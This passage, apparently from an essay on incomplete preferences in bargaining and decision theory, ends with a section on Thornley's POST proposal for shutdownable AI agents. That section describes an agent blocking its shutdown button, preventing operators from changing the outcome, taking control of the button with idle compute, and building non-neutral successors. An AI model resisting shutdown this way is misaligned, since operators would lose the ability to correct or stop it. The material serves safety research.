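for some weight w between 0 and 1. A coarse Nash solution may use several weights at once. It then rejects an outcome only if another feasible outcome has a higher product on every weight, and permits all the rest.

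In the example without sausage, w = 1/2 gives pepperoni, and w = 2/3 happens to give the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery. If John and David agree only that w lies between 1/2 and 2/3, they may choose any lottery over pepperoni and anchovy with at most a 1/3 chance of anchovy.

Nakada and Nakamura reach these rules by weakening the requirement that a group's choices follow from one complete ranking. Suppose a group finds an equitable outcome and a richer but unequal outcome incomparable, and accepts either. Then an improved version of the equitable outcome becomes available. The group might naturally drop the original equitable outcome and still accept the unequal one. The usual axiom forbids this, because it requires that two outcomes that were both acceptable either both remain acceptable or both be dropped. Only the coarse solutions satisfy the weaker axioms and some standard conditions. They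 range from a single weighted Nash solution to a rule that permits every outcome unless another is better for everyone. Each always permits whatever some weighted Nash solution would choose.

So even successful negotiation can leave the merger's preferences incomplete. The members may rule out every option that is bad for all of them and still lack a common standard for choosing among the rest. For any single problem, they can then toss a coin or let someone decide, which gives them an efficient outcome without committing them to a ranking for other problems.

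If the members applied a fixed bargaining rule afresh to every choice, the merger would not be an expected utility maximiser either. When the two business partners have a disagreement point of zero, Nash's product is 0 for both outcome A and outcome B, but 25 for a coin toss between them. A merger that ranks lotteries by this product has complete preferences but violates independence. To get a fixed weighted sum, the members have to bargain once over complete plans and then keep to the result.

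### Members with several utility functions

Bargaining theory usually gives each party one utility function, but a member with incomplete preferences has a set of utility functions. Fay, whose rates run from 1/2 to 1, favours the fame offer and has no preference about the love offer. Lou, whose rates run from 1 to 2, favours the love offer and, in Kurata and Nakamura's terms, reserves judgment on the fame offer. Neither member opposes either offer.

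Whether Fay and Lou need a contract therefore depends on whether a preferential gap counts as a veto. If a member vetoes everything she does not positively favour, they refuse both offers, and they consent to a contract to accept both only when p is between 4/11 and 7/11, the same range as for the members at t = 1/2 and t = 2. If a member vetoes only what she objects to, they accept both offers for any p without a contract. Both find the rate t = 1 reasonable, and each trade is worth 0.2 at that rate, so neither can say that accepting is worse.

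They might also settle their own rates before they bargain. If Fay decides on 3/4 and Lou on 3/2, each definitely opposes one of the offers, and they need a contract after all. But accepting both offers now benefits both of them for any p between 2/11 and 8/11. Members who have settled their rates can agree to more contracts than members who insist on an improvement by every standard they have.

Some theorists model the undecided member herself as a negotiation. De Marco and Morgan (2009), in *Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution Equilibria*, take up John Roemer's 2005 proposal for games in which each player has several criteria and no fixed view of their relative importance. Roemer treated a player as an organisation, such as a political party or trade union, with one faction for each criterion. The factions bargain over the player's strategy, and if they fail to agree, the player plays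 a status quo strategy.

Roemer modelled this internal bargaining with weighted Nash solutions. He found that they can reproduce every Pareto–Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no player could do better on one criterion without doing worse on another, given what the other players do. With suitable weights, the factions could therefore agree on any of these equilibria, so the bargaining model does not narrow the set.

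De Marco and Morgan use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead and show that it does narrow down the equilibria. Under this solution, a player with two criteria divides the gain on each criterion by the largest possible gain on it, then maximises the smaller of the two fractions. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if the payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own strategy and the fallback changes continuously with the other players' strategies.

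Consider the fame-and-love agent as an organisation with one faction at t = 1/2 and one at t = 2, in a market where 60% of offers are fame offers. Suppose the factions always accept love offers. They both gain if they accept more than 38% of the fame offers, and with suitable weights the Nash solution can give any acceptance rate above 38%. With equal weights it gives 77%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 74%. The rates are close, but the agent's preferences again do not determine which method to use.

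When undecided parties bargain, the number of standards grows further. *An equitable solution for multicriteria bargaining games* (2007) proposes a solution for agents who judge a negotiated result by several criteria. The solution is based on the distance from a "utopian" vector of minimum levels. It is one of the leximin solutions, which first make the worst result as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on. Like the cautious ranking of fame and love, it needs a common unit for the criteria.

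Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such a negotiation has completed anyone's preferences. In *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Sophie Bade considers firms that care about both profits and sales but may be unable to say how much of one they would trade for the other. Any weighted sum of the two with positive weights completes such a firm's preferences. Bade shows that, under a concavity condition, the equilibria among these firms are exactly the equilibria of the games in which each firm maximises some weighted sum. A single observation of the firms' behaviour is therefore always consistent with complete preferences. To detect incompleteness, an observer would have to watch the same firm in several games and find that no single set of weights fits its behaviour in all of them.

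## Do gaps survive repeated choice and self-modification?

A merger may lose its gaps even if its members sign no further contracts. If it follows a rule such as DSM, its past choices limit its later ones, and with enough of these limits it might behave as if its preferences were complete. It might also decide to change its preferences.

### Trammelling

In the souring pump, the fame-and-love agent swaps (10, 0) for (0, 10), and under DSM she must then refuse (9, 0). Her preferences have a gap between (0, 10) and (9, 0), but someone who saw only the second choice would conclude that she preferred (0, 10). *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses the worry that such restrictions build up until an agent with gaps acts exactly like an agent without them, which Petersen calls trammelling.

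In a part of the essay written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that trammelling does not happen to an agent that knows which choices lie ahead. Such an agent chooses between complete plans, and a plan that ends with (9, 0) was unacceptable from the start because she could have kept (10, 0). Swapping the fame for the love therefore ruled out nothing new. The essay compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay over water.

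In a comment on the essay, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the first step. The agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If we care about what the agent does, it matters little that other plans were also acceptable.

Evren's result about undominated lotteries supports Wentworth. If agents can toss a coin to choose between complete plans, then for any acceptable plan the fame-and-love agent follows, there is a fixed t such that an agent valuing every bundle at x + t·y could follow the same plan.

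Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. This is true, and it shows that the agent still has its gaps. But a merger that plans for everything it expects to face chooses its plan only once. Members who do badly under that plan gain nothing from the fact that the merger could have picked another. After that, the gaps can affect what the merger does only when something happens that the plan does not cover.

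### Offers that the agent did not foresee

Petersen also considers agents that are unaware of some future offers, meaning that they assign those offers no probability. His results cover decision trees without chance events. If the agent discovers only new ways to reach options it already knew about, its choice stays as free as before. For example, if the fame-and-love agent takes (0, 10) instead of (10, 0) and then learns that she can still switch to (10, 0), she may switch or not.

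New options can restrict her choices. Suppose she takes (0, 10) and someone unexpectedly offers her (9, 0). Petersen's extended rule, Global-DSM, forbids her from accepting, because she knew earlier that (10, 0) was available. She never compared all three bundles when she made her plan, so Petersen accepts that this is trammelling. The table shows how she must respond to unexpected offers of fame for her ten units of love.

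| Fame she gave up to get the love | Must refuse | May accept or refuse | Must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the love was a gift) | 5 or less | between 5 and 20 | 20 or more |
| 10 | less than 10 | from 10 to just under 20 | 20 or more |
| 19 | less than 19 | from 19 to just under 20 | 20 or more |

The more fame she gives up, the less freedom she has later, but she always keeps some, because she would never have given up 20 units of fame for 10 of love. Her past choices also restrict her less as she moves to larger bundles. If she swaps the love for (15, 0), and then that for (0, 29), the most fame she has ever given up is 15, and her preferences alone require her to refuse 14.5 units or less.

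Petersen proves a general limit on trammelling by sorting options into comparability classes. The agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. The agent remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes, however many unforeseen offers arrive. The best option in each class stays open because nothing the agent gave up can be better than it.

This proof assumes that comparability is transitive, which is false for the fame-and-love agent. She can compare nine units of fame with both four units of fame and four units of love, but she can't compare four units of fame with four units of love. More generally, the assumption fails for any agent that has gaps but ranks one option above all the others, because it can compare everything with that option. Most of the mergers considered so far are like this if they might be offered something all their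 members want. They can still choose freely between incomparable options that aren't worse than any option they know of, but only one such option may be left.

### Deciding to fill the gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* responds to a counterargument, which it credits to Nate Soares, implying that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. The most obvious motive would be to avoid money pumps. Thornley (*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, 2025) answers that an agent can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it, whether or not philosophers consider that rational.

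Thornley concludes that such agents can keep their gaps. His answer removes one reason to fill the gaps, but the agent still has no evident reason to keep them, because filling a gap leads to nothing the agent disprefers. For example, if the fame-and-love agent adopted x + y as her only valuation, she would then follow a plan that her old preferences also permitted.

Whether she keeps her gaps may therefore depend on what she does when she has no preference. Thornley defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing between them at random. If she treats changes to her own preferences this way, she will probably fill the gaps eventually. If she has a 1% chance of filling them at each opportunity, the gaps have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred opportunities and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. She would have no reason to reopen them afterwards, because letting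 another valuation guide her choices could only make her worse off by the standard of x + y. But under the status-quo rule she would keep her gaps, since she would make only changes she strictly prefers.

Even a small loss can rule out self-modification. In the earlier market with random exchange rates, maximising x + y gave her an expected 8.1 units of fame and 7.5 of love. If she gave up 0.1 units of fame to make x + y her only valuation, she would expect 8.0 and 7.5. She could instead make the same trades without changing her preferences and keep the 0.1 units, so DSM forbids giving them up.

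But keeping gaps may take effort, since the agent has to search for plans and remember what it gave up. Suppose this effort lowers her fame by 0.1 units, while applying a formula doesn't lower it at all. Then for any plan she might follow with her gaps, she could adopt a valuation that leads to the same trades and keep the 0.1 units. DSM would require her to fill the gaps, at least if she foresaw every choice she would face. A merger is probably closer to this case, because its offices have to share records and coordinate their plans.

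### Effects on other choices

Timothy L. Williamson has argued that filling one gap distorts an agent's choices among other options. For example, suppose the fame-and-love agent decides to prefer five units of fame to four of love. If her preferences still satisfy the axioms for a utility set, she can no longer use any t above 1.25. She must therefore also prefer 13 units of fame to ten of love, although she previously had a gap between those options and may never have thought about that comparison.

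She might try to avoid this by filling each gap separately. Suppose she decides to trade four units of love for five of fame whenever she can, and 14 units of fame for ten of love. Starting with 28 units of fame and no love, she makes the second trade twice and has 20 units of love and no fame. She then makes the first trade five times and ends up with 25 units of fame and no love. Her new preferences require these trades, which her old ones only permitted. They also contain a cycle, which exposes her to the pumps that work even on agents that look ahead.

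So an agent cannot safely fill just one gap and leave the rest of its preferences alone. This is a good reason not to fill gaps casually, especially for a merger, whose members might settle a minor dispute in favour of fame without noticing that they have also settled a major one. It is a weaker objection to adopting a single valuation for everything. Doing so also changes many other choices, but it never leads the agent to a plan that its old preferences rank below another available plan.

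### Keeping options open

An agent has a better reason to keep a gap if it expects to learn more about what it wants. In 1979 the economist David Kreps modelled people who value flexibility because they do not yet know their future tastes. They may prefer a menu of several options to any single option on it.

Suppose the fame-and-love agent can choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) today, or wait until tomorrow, when she will have settled on either t = 1/2 or t = 2.

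| Choice | Value if she settles on t = 1/2 | Value if she settles on t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| take the fame today | 10 | 10 |
| take the love today | 5 | 20 |
| wait, then choose | 10 | 20 |

Waiting is at least as good as either immediate choice in both cases, and better than each in one case. If she had permanently adopted x + 1.1y, she would take the love. Had she otherwise settled on t = 1/2, that would give her only half the value she could have had. But there is a limit to what she would give up to wait. If waiting means losing one unit of whatever she picks, it is worth 9 or 18, depending on the case, and she again has a gap between waiting and choosing today.

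Flexibility helps only if she will know more by the time she has to choose. In 2012 Eric Danan, Ani Guerdjikova and Alexander Zimper modelled someone who expects to still be undecided then and dislikes it, because she fears picking what turns out to be the worst option. She prefers menus with fewer undominated options, so she may want someone to take either the fame or the love off the menu. She may then have a reason to fill her gaps, but she could instead commit to one option and leave her preferences as they are.

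It therefore matters why a merger's members are undecided. If they are still forming their views, permanently adopting x + y gives up the chance to act on what they later decide. If the gaps are a settled part of their preferences, there is no reason to expect waiting to help.

### An AI safety proposal that depends on gaps

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that do not resist being shut down, so it matters in practice whether the gaps last. An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between operating for a short time and operating for a long time, but any slight improvement to one would give it a reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. A preferential gap can survive such improvements. If an agent with gaps later filled them, it might start to resist shutdown.

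Thornley first called this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. He now proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. From POST and some further conditions, Thornley derives Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probabilities of different lengths. Training gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extends this method to language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,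 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also connects the shutdown problem to incomplete preferences.

A simple example shows what neutrality does. Suppose an agent wants coins and can block its shutdown button at the cost of one coin.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Expected coins |
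|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| block the button | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because it expects more coins that way. A neutral agent's weights on early and late shutdown don't depend on whether it blocks the button. It leaves the button alone because that brings one more coin than blocking, whether shutdown is early or late.

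Petersen's limit on trammelling applies much better to a POST-agent than to the fame-and-love agent. Enough extra fame closes the fame-and-love agent's gap between four units of fame and four of love, but no improvement, however large, closes a POST-agent's gap between trajectories of different lengths. If the POST-agent can rank all trajectories of the same length, each length forms its own comparability class. The best trajectory of each length then remains a permissible choice, whatever unforeseen offers arrive.

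Wentworth was still worried that the agent would choose at the start whether the button would be pressed, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen agreed that gaps and DSM are not enough to prevent this without the proposal's other conditions. Thornley's answer is that resisting shutdown uses up time or energy, which makes it worse for the agent at every length. Trammelling can fill gaps, but it does not reverse preferences that the agent already has. This answer depends on resistance using up resources the agent could use for something else. One commenter pointed out that a system with idle computing capacity might be able to take control of its button without giving up any such resources.

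Thornley now says that a POST-agent's preferences are complete in deployment. Presumably, each available action leaves some chance of every trajectory length, and the agent can rank such actions. It then matters less whether the gaps last than whether the agent stays neutral, meaning that it ignores the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent might modify itself or build successors so that they are not neutral. Thornley expects that doing so secretly would not be worthwhile for the agent, so people should be able to notice and intervene. But this does not give the agent a reason to stay neutral.

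The agent's developers may have a reason to remove its preference gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A standard agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent varies between the short and the long game, so it often misses coins, and its loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more of them. Thorstad sees this as a large loss of performance in exchange for safety. If developers agree, further training for performance could remove the gaps even if the agent never would.
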